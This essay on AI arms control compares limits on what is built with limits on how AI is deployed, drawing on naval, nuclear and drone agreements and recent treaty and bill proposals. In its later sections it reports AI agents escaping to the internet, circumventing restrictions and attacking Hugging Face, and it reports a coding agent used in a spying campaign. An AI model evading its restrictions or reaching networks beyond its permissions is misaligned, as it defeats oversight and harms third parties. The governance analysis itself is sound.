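# Limiting how AI is deployed instead of what is built: what arms control history shows

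## Limits on weapons and limits on their use

Arms control is cooperation between rival states over their weapons and armed forces to make war less likely or less destructive. The best-known arms control agreements are treaties that cap or ban a weapon. Other agreements let states keep their weapons but set rules for handling them, such as how close warships may sail to one another, how fast a crew can launch a missile, or what a government must announce before a test. States face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. They could forbid anyone to build AI systems above some level of ability, or they could allow such systems to be built and restrict how people use them.

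A capability limit restricts what anyone may build or possess. A deployment limit restricts how people may operate something that already exists, but not whether they may possess it.

### Why enemies cooperate at all

In the United States in the 1950s, disarmament and military policy seemed like opposites. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked sounding "soft on Communism". Most supporters of disarmament expected it either to result from better relations between the superpowers or to produce them.

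Around 1960 a group of scholars in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including the economist Thomas Schelling, broke with both camps. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005), first published in 1960, gives the core of the argument. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, whoever fires first gains a great deal, and each government knows that the other knows it. In a tense week, a false radar reading could then set off a war that neither government wanted, because holding back would seem more likely to lead to being attacked than to peace. Both sides would be safer if striking first brought less advantage, and each might sensibly give up some of its own capacity for surprise to get that result. This does not require trust. Schelling thought that open distrust on both sides might even help, since pretended trust would obscure what the two had in common.

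On this view, the number of weapons is no longer the obvious measure of success. Schelling left it open whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms or "arrangements superimposed on existing armaments". He suggested, for example, that each superpower might let the other build observation posts on its soil, so that both would have better warning of an attack. In 1961 he and Morton Halperin, a younger specialist in nuclear strategy, made the argument in a book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they named three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of any war that does break out. Rules of conduct mostly serve the first aim.

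### Structural and operational arms control

Analysts later named the two approaches structural and operational arms control. In the RAND Corporation study *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, Davis (1988) defines the first as affecting the size and composition of forces, and the second as affecting their operations and readiness.

New START, the last treaty to cap the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, is an example of structural arms control. The course text *Forms of arms control* lists its ceilings: 700 deployed delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers), 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers in all. "Deployed" here describes weapons in the field, and the treaty limits how many there are. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is an operational example. It set rules for how American and Soviet warships and aircraft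 behaved near each other but did not require either navy to give up any vessels.

Operational limits can be far more elaborate than that. Davis wanted NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to sort their army units into categories of readiness and agree on a ceiling for each category. Each alliance would keep enough ready units to defend the front. He estimated this at roughly 25 to 35 divisions if the two sides were about equal. Any excess units would stay at low readiness until the parties eliminated them. Mobilizing past the ceiling would count as a provocation even in a crisis, so an attacker would find it harder to explain away its preparations.

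He did not think the two kinds of arms control should be kept separate. The effect of an operational rule depends on the forces it applies to. NATO had fewer divisions and depended more on keeping them ready, so a readiness limit that looked equal on paper could have left it worse off, depending on how many divisions the other side kept.

Two related terms overlap with this one. A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of data. Such measures are voluntary, according to Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a United Nations study of military AI. Some, such as hotlines, do not restrict what anyone does. "Behavioral arms control" is a more recent term. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, use it for informal initiatives that address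 actions that can lead to escalation, such as exercises or deployments in certain areas, rather than treaty limits on the number of weapons. Current proposals mix these types. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) propose that China, Russia and the United States notify one another of missile and space launches, which builds confidence, and respect keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites, which constrains movement.

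The line between limiting a weapon and limiting its use is not always clear. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, groups agreements by the stage at which they apply, from research through development, production and fielding to use in war. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons applies early, by restricting access to the technology. The land-mine ban covers production and stockpiles. The protocol on blinding lasers is unusual because it forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently but does not cap a laser's power, so the ban depends on the weapon's intended purpose.

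### From training to release

Following an AI system from its making to its use helps show where comparable rules could apply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, divides this process into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and clean data, and they can already limit what a model learns at this stage by filtering out dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the next stage, they feed the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the network makes mistakes. Those strengths, called the model weights, are numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have enough computer chips. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands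 of specialized chips for weeks or months. It is the most conspicuous point for a capability limit because so much hardware has to work on one job.

In post-training, the developer refines this base model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. This takes less computing power than pre-training, but a growing share of recent improvement has come from it, so developers could still improve their models under a limit on pre-training alone.

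The fourth stage, system integration, turns a model into a product. For example, GPT-5 is a model that OpenAI built, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications to such models. At this stage a developer decides what the model can access, and a rule about connections would apply to that decision. Some systems are agents, which take actions in a computer environment, such as running code or buying goods, as well as producing text. Rules for agents could govern how much they do before a person checks their work.

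Deployment follows, when people start to use the system for real work. Each use involves running the trained model, a process called inference. Developers may keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet (a closed-weight release) or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release). A company that sells access can change the terms or cut off a customer. After an open-weight release, any rule on use has to bind the users themselves, because the developer cannot recall the weights from other people's computers.

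A limit that takes effect at public release does not cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company before or without releasing it. Many systems are used this way before customers see them, and the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public use. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change company code or start new training runs. Anthropic's chief executive has put the AI-written share of the company's internal code at about 90%.

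The last stage is monitoring and updating. Developers keep adjusting a system after release, so any rule on its use has to cover the system as it changes.

### Three deployment limits and one ban

A system's deployment mode is who may use it and for what, such as research only, vetted users, the general public, or nuclear command. A rule limiting the deployment mode might let a developer build a model skilled in laboratory biology and run it every day, but only for approved institutes.

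The autonomy level is how much a system may do before a human must approve. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user operates and the agent helps on request. At the higher levels, the user is first a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver of consequential steps, and finally an observer who can do little beyond an emergency stop. They treat the level as a design decision separate from skill, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

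Industry practice supports the same conclusion. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI agent at the oil company ExxonMobil two grades, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. Managers can raise or lower an agent's permission without changing its capability, but permission cannot exceed capability. At the middle permission level, an agent may act if a person approves the action or if someone can undo or mitigate it. An agent that edits code in a version-controlled archive can meet this condition, while one that sends commands to a chemical plant does not. A treaty rule might bar AI agents from sending any command to power-grid equipment until a named person has approved it.

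A connectivity limit restricts which networks, tools or other systems an AI system may reach, and at what data rate. Connectivity is separate from autonomy; Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can call only a calculator. A rule might bar a model under test from the internet, or cap the data leaving the building that holds its weights at one gigabyte a day. At that rate, copying out a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, but the system could still send about 250,000 text replies a day at four kilobytes each.

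A capability ban, by comparison, stops a system from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its limits in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations used in a training run. It forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Other drafts define the banned systems by their abilities and cover both building and use. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) covers systems that match or exceed human performance across many domains.

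Each of these has a rough military ancestor.

| Limit on AI | Nearest military practice | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mode | Rules on a weapon's purpose, such as the blinding-laser protocol | A laser built to blind has a telltale design. One set of weights can serve a chemist and a general at the same moment. |
| Autonomy level | Ceilings on combat-ready units; de-alerting | Readying army reserves means calling up hundreds of thousands of people. Removing an approval step can be a change of settings. |
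| Connectivity limit | Distances between ships; keep-out zones for satellites | Ships and satellites have positions that others can track. A new network link may show nothing on the outside. |
| Ban on large training runs | Caps on missiles and warheads | Each extra missile needs a factory. Extra copies of a trained model need only storage, and chips to run them. |

The failures in the right-hand column arise because software is easier to copy and change than a weapon like a warship. A warship takes years to build, can be in only one place at a time and needs a shipyard for any serious change, whereas software can be in many places at once and its owner can reconfigure it in an afternoon. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems tend to change continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that a public product needs, so there may be no obvious time to inspect them. A developer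 can also copy part of a model's skill without its weights by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Chips are the main exception, since they are physical and expensive and every copy needs some.

### Four questions

How much the military record can teach about AI depends on four questions. One is whether rivals find it easier to agree on conduct than on what each may own. Another is about verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply. States know how to count launchers and watch ships at sea, but it is far from obvious how they would check a setting inside a data center.

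The third question is whether a limit on use survives a crisis. That depends in large part on reversal time, the time a party needs to undo the limit and return to the forbidden practice. Nuclear strategists have long argued about reversal time when discussing de-alerting, which means changing nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch.

Finally, rules about the use of a weapon assume that it is fairly harmless in storage. An AI system, however, might do damage while its developer is still testing it, or thieves might copy its weights before anyone has decided how to use it. In either case, a rule that applies only to use would come too late.

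## The case for limiting how AI is used

Most of the case for limiting use comes from American defense analysts writing about military AI. Two central figures are Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. Neither expects armed forces to give up AI altogether, and both ask which uses rivals could agree to give up.

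### Why aim at the use

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a total ban on AI is infeasible because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It compares a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which would have left unclear whether, for example, a merchant steamship carrying troops broke it. Between 1868 and 1936, governments instead signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aerial bombing and submarines, and did not restrict chemistry or the combustion engine. A ban on AI would also need a great many parties, because companies and governments around the world already have the technology. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, proposals for AI arms control often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities because broad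 bans and software are both hard to police.

The argument is weaker against a ban on only the most advanced systems, since few companies can afford to train them and governments may be able to track the chips required. Lamberth and Scharre themselves think restricting large-scale computing could be a particularly effective way to deny a rival the most advanced abilities, so they favor some controls on the technology as well as on its use. But they warn that better algorithms could gradually weaken such controls. From 2012 to 2021, the computing needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. At that rate, a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable systems each year.

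A government that accepts a limit on one use of AI keeps its models, chips and engineers, and can return to the forbidden practice if the agreement fails. This makes the limit easy to accept but also easy to abandon. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the United States generally opposes capability limits but has been willing to consider limits on AI in nuclear weapons.

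Rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report (2021) describes the risks. AI systems often perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. Two opposing machines may interact in ways that neither side's programmers foresaw, as trading algorithms have done in financial markets. Commanders cannot recall a drone that has lost radio contact, even if their governments have just agreed to stop fighting. And when a machine opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether anyone meant it to. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, thinks the danger is greatest between the United States and China. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that in naval warfare with missiles the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, so a commander who mistakes an accident for an attack would face the pressure to strike first that worried Schelling.

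The last part of the argument is that each side can answer a breach in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Before ratifying the 1925 protocol against poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. With AI, retaliation could come the same day. If one military lets its machines fire without approval, its rival can remove its own approval step. That speed makes the threat of retaliation credible, but the threat works only if the rival notices the breach, and retaliation could end restraint on both sides within hours.

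### A test drawn from past arms control

Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present to find out why some succeeded. They concluded that success depends on desirability (whether states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they can keep it).

The desirability of limiting a weapon depends on its military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes, how hard it is to use without killing civilians, and the risk that it will upset the political order or provoke a war. Military value counts most. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. Most governments have given up gas, while the nuclear powers keep their far more horrible weapons because these offer an advantage that nothing else can. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear,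 whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether other parties can see that they do, and how many countries must join.

The ban on blinding lasers does well on most of these criteria. People find deliberate blinding cruel, although Scharre and Lamberth remark that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. Armies give up little by obeying the ban, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily and have a similar effect in battle. The rule has no exceptions for particular targets. Improvements in lasers have not made the ban obsolete, because it depends on what a laser is designed to do.

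The rules of submarine warfare let navies keep submarines but required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply at the start of the First World War. But even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine, so obeying the rule meant giving up much of the weapon's value and endangering the submarine's crew. Germany began sinking ships without warning, and a 1936 protocol that repeated the rule also failed in the Second World War.

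Limits on bombing cities failed for other reasons. In 1907 governments banned the bombardment of "undefended" cities, but they did not foresee how little air defenses would do to stop bombers. Even so, Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, partly because Hitler feared retaliation. In August 1940 German crews flew off target and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

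This record weakens the case for limits on use. In Scharre and Lamberth's assessment, complete bans on weapons such as gas and land mines have mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others collapsed in war. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked where the partial rules failed. Their list of successes is somewhat generous, since it includes the ban on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor China signed that ban, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war.

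Scharre and Lamberth reply that the partial rules failed in wartime. Complicated rules have lasted longer in peacetime, particularly when only Washington and Moscow had to agree. A limit on use, such as "No machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon", can also be as absolute as a ban on a weapon.

### What follows for a rule on AI

By this test, the most promising rule on AI would forbid one use outright, leave another way to do the same job, cover behavior that outsiders can see, and need few parties. Three possible rules meet these criteria to different degrees.

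A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons is clear, and only nine countries would need to join. A nuclear war started by a software error would also be about as horrible as anything in Scharre and Lamberth's survey. But some governments would give up more than others by joining. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. The 2021 CNAS report warns that, without one, it might be quicker to strike first or to fire on a false alarm. Outsiders also could not see whether a country had complied.

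A rule on how uncrewed ships behave near other ships does better. Navies give up almost nothing, and anyone nearby can watch.

A rule that armed drones must always have a human operator would be hard to sustain in war. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Their critical weakness is the link to the operator, which an enemy can attack, and a drone that can finish its mission alone does not have this weakness. Requiring the link would be much like requiring submarines to surface, because the side that obeyed would lose more of its weapons. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart expects armies to drop any such restraint under the pressure of large-scale combat.

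The London bombing also suggests a problem for all three rules. AI systems make errors that their operators do not expect, so a government could break a rule without intending to and provoke retaliation. The best-developed proposals deal mainly with this danger.

### Rules for encounters between machines

In a 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They modeled it partly on the 1972 naval agreement and partly on maritime prize law, which began in the twelfth century. Prize law governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack and how it had to treat their crews. Captains at sea had to act without instructions from home, as an autonomous drone may have to.

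The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces. Governments could also tell one another about deployments in disputed areas and set up military consultations, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress. The report also suggests using markings, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a craft is, and closing some places, such as demilitarized zones and airliner routes, to autonomous craft. Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be as self-enforcing as possible. For example, if every country announces that its drones will fire only when fired upon, no country has much reason to shoot first.

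Other navies can check most of this by watching what a drone does, without inspecting its software. The markings are less convincing, because a government could paint a false signal on a drone, and even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing.

Kahn (2023) has since taken up the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, stressing that after an accident, governments need an agreed way to assign responsibility and step back from a fight. Philanthropic money helped start the research. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the proposal. At a workshop that followed, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

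Horowitz still supported the agreement in 2026, but with modest expectations. He thinks the 1972 agreement lowered the risk of accidental conflict only mildly and expects an AI version to work best in peacetime. It is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident, and the information governments share about their systems might help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more dangerous. He would prefer to share something like the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, which make the weapon safer without making it more powerful, but he says it is unclear how that could work for AI.

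Shugart's 2024 proposals are more specific and focus on the United States and China. He begins with gaps in the existing rules. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it, and the drone was lost. He says the same maneuvers would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A 2014 memorandum between Washington and Beijing has similar gaps. It appears to leave uncrewed ships out of its definition of a warship, and it discourages commanders from pointing lasers at people but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls.

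He proposes closing these gaps in three stages:

- The United States, ideally with allies, declares that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft.
- Washington and Beijing make small changes to their agreements to the same effect.
- They negotiate a fuller agreement. It would set radio frequencies on which uncrewed craft can communicate with crewed ones, protect navigation sensors from interference, and forbid nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

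The fuller agreement could also include a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and zones where uncrewed craft would be unarmed. Either government could suspend the measures, except the nuclear ban, at any time.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested such measures in a tabletop war game. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them, according to the news site Breaking Defense. That makes sense if the main benefit is fewer collisions. But Shugart also concludes from scenario exercises that the rules might not hold in a full crisis, because governments may want to harass or shoot down each other's drones to apply pressure without killing anyone.

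His report also explains that a rival can observe a drone's position, movements, lights and broadcasts, but cannot easily tell whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled, when it will shoot back, or whether it carries a nuclear weapon. The ban on nuclear weapons, the only measure that neither side could suspend, is therefore among the hardest to check. Nothing in the plan limits how autonomous a drone may be, and the most developed proposals regulate visible conduct instead.

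### From drones to AI agents

The same reasoning can apply to general AI agents, since limits on autonomy and connectivity do not weaken the model. Governments could let companies build and sell the strongest agents they can, while agreeing to keep those agents away from a few critical systems.

Accidents involving AI could also cause serious harm. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, published remarks warning that a government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* describes a nonbinding Chinese proposal for safeguards on how people design, deploy and operate agents. The newsletter logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests a voluntary channel, closer to the naval model, through which the two governments would tell each other about malfunctions,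 loss of control and theft by third parties. The channel would not cover hostile acts by either state.

Most of the drone measures have a rough equivalent for agents, but rivals would usually see less.

| Measure for drones | Equivalent for AI agents | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Areas closed to autonomous craft | Networks closed to agents (a connectivity limit) | Little, unless an agent enters the rival's own network |
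| A human decides on nuclear launch | A named person approves certain actions (a limit on autonomy) | Almost nothing, since approval happens inside the operator's systems |
| Lights, markings and radio signals | Agents identify themselves to the systems they contact | Agents that identify themselves, but not those that do not |
| "Gone rogue" signal and hotline | Notice that a developer has lost control of an agent | The notice, if the developer's government sends one |

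The case is weaker for AI than at sea. A government may not notice a breach, and then it cannot retaliate. A rule would also have to cover companies in many countries and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, not just a few navies. And customers pay for agents partly because they work without supervision, so a general ceiling on autonomy would make them much less useful, as it would for drones. By Lamberth and Scharre's test, a short list of forbidden connections has a better chance, because it is simple and few businesses need an unsupervised agent that can reach a nuclear command system.

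### Forbidding what nobody wanted

A skeptic might say that governments sign such rules only when they don't want to do what the rules forbid. Horowitz and Scharre partly concede this. They write that if a country cheated on a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, other countries would lose little, since most governments would presumably sign only if the pledge matched what they already did.

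A rule for preventing accidents is useful even if no one is tempted to break it. No driver wants a head-on collision, but drivers still need to agree on which side of the road to use. A rule about how drones pass each other is useful for the same reason.

The objection has more force against rules meant to stop a deliberate act, but some governments have wanted what these rules would forbid. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Russian officers have raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and as of 2021 Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A ban on such systems would therefore restrain Russia if it signed. Horowitz expects the governments least sure that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the least willing to sign, and those governments are also the most tempted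 by automation.

Scharre and Lamberth also argue that states sometimes give up useful weapons. Gas is still useful in war because the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Most armies refrain from using it anyway, because the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation outweigh the advantage. Syria's government used it on its own people, who had no gas to retaliate with. A rule on AI might fail in the same way between a strong country and a weak one.

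A use of AI may also be easiest to forbid before anyone depends on it. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements and argue that governments should act before armed forces build autonomous systems into their doctrine. It may already be late for some uses. The paper describes an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 that killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. The likely cause was outdated data in an AI targeting system that the Pentagon was already using.

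A weakness of early rules is that their drafters have to guess how a technology will develop. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from canisters, which the ban did not cover. Scharre and Lamberth recommend writing early rules around a weapon's purpose, as the drafters of the laser ban did, instead of its technical details. For AI, that would mean forbidding a particular act, such as launching a nuclear weapon without a human decision, whatever software carries it out.

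## The case for limiting what is built, and the case against both

A pledge that only humans will launch nuclear weapons depends on governments keeping control of their own systems and still wanting to honor the pledge. People who favor capability limits doubt that either condition will hold for the most advanced AI, so they want to stop anyone from building it. Other critics expect rival governments to avoid or break both treaty limits on building AI and treaty limits on deploying it.

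### Why a rule on use may come too late

A developer's promise to offer a powerful model only to approved laboratories would not bind a thief who copied the weights, or anyone who downloaded an open-weight model. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to limit training, accept that it is already too late to control some models. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more computation than the draft would allow. They had published the weights of many of these, so the draft would not ban their use.

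Rules on access can also fail without theft. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who oppose a treaty on building as well, give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Chinese customers could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI nominally closed the region. And in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four of the break-ins succeeded. These were company rules, which have less force than a treaty, but a treaty on deployment modes would probably rely on the same companies to screen the same customers.

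A government can also reverse a deployment limit quickly. If it already has a model that can plan cyberattacks, it may need only to change a setting, whereas under a capability limit it would first have to train the model. Training takes time, which gives rivals a chance to notice and respond.

Finally, a system might do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A connectivity limit would have covered this test, unlike a rule on public release, but OpenAI had already restricted these agents and they got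 around the restrictions.

Scher and colleagues add that arms control can usually tolerate a few violations, but not in the case of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a success by most accounts, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. They think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, even if its developer made it by accident. They would therefore stop work well before the point of danger, since nobody knows where that point is. If they are right about the stakes, limiting use is inadequate, but a limit on building would have to work every time, which few if any arms control agreements have done.

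### A treaty between Washington and Beijing

Proposals to cap the computing used in training go back at least to 2023, when Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Computing is an imperfect measure of danger, and the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats it as an "initial filter" for finding risky models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do. But no one can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will need.

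The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence built with present methods to be uncontrollable. Its draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would set a tighter limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models, so that nobody could improve them much, but people could go on using current systems.

To keep training visible, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a group small enough to stay undeclared would be too slow for a forbidden run.

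Better algorithms would undermine this arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^22, and the 16 chips could train it in under a month. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose systems, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

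Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members, and both would have to agree on every new measure. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor facilities and keep the technical definitions up to date. Its director could change a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

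Before a training run between the two thresholds could start, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve it in writing, so either country could block a run in the other. The draft also provides for interviews with researchers, asylum for whistleblowers, and up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in any one country.

The inspection rule has a serious flaw. The council must agree unanimously before anyone inspects a suspected site, so as drafted, either of its two founding members could veto an inspection on its own soil. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services and on penalties, which begin with diplomacy and sanctions and end with unspecified action to disrupt the forbidden project. The draft justifies that action as self-defense, but between nuclear powers it could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

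Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets and forgoing some useful AI. They also say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it. Their plan for reaching an agreement starts with confidence-building and transparency measures, so its early stages would look much like what Horowitz and Scharre propose.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

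In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence through American law alone. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' early summary also covered systems that only match people, which the bill's definition may leave out.

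The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying such a system. The bill therefore combines a permanent capability limit with a licensing rule for deployment.

The bill's ban extends well below superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, even inside a company. These traits include the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that people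 already use, while the draft treaty would leave those systems running.

Sanders and Casar want the new department to monitor advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Reason notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

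A ban based on a system's abilities is harder to apply in advance than one based on computing power, because a developer can usually find out whether a system has a forbidden ability only by training it. Once trained, the system could escape or someone could steal a copy, which is what a ban on building is meant to prevent. The temporary pause would remove this risk, but only while it lasted.

The bill also binds only people and companies under American law. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but American companies would have to stop before any agreement existed. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who called for a federal AI agency in 2023,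 argues that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Casar has since talked of a narrower bill aimed at AI that builds better AI.

### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. He also thinks a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months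 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposes three steps, not necessarily in order:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
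- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

The plan would not ban any kind of model. Companies would keep training new ones, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

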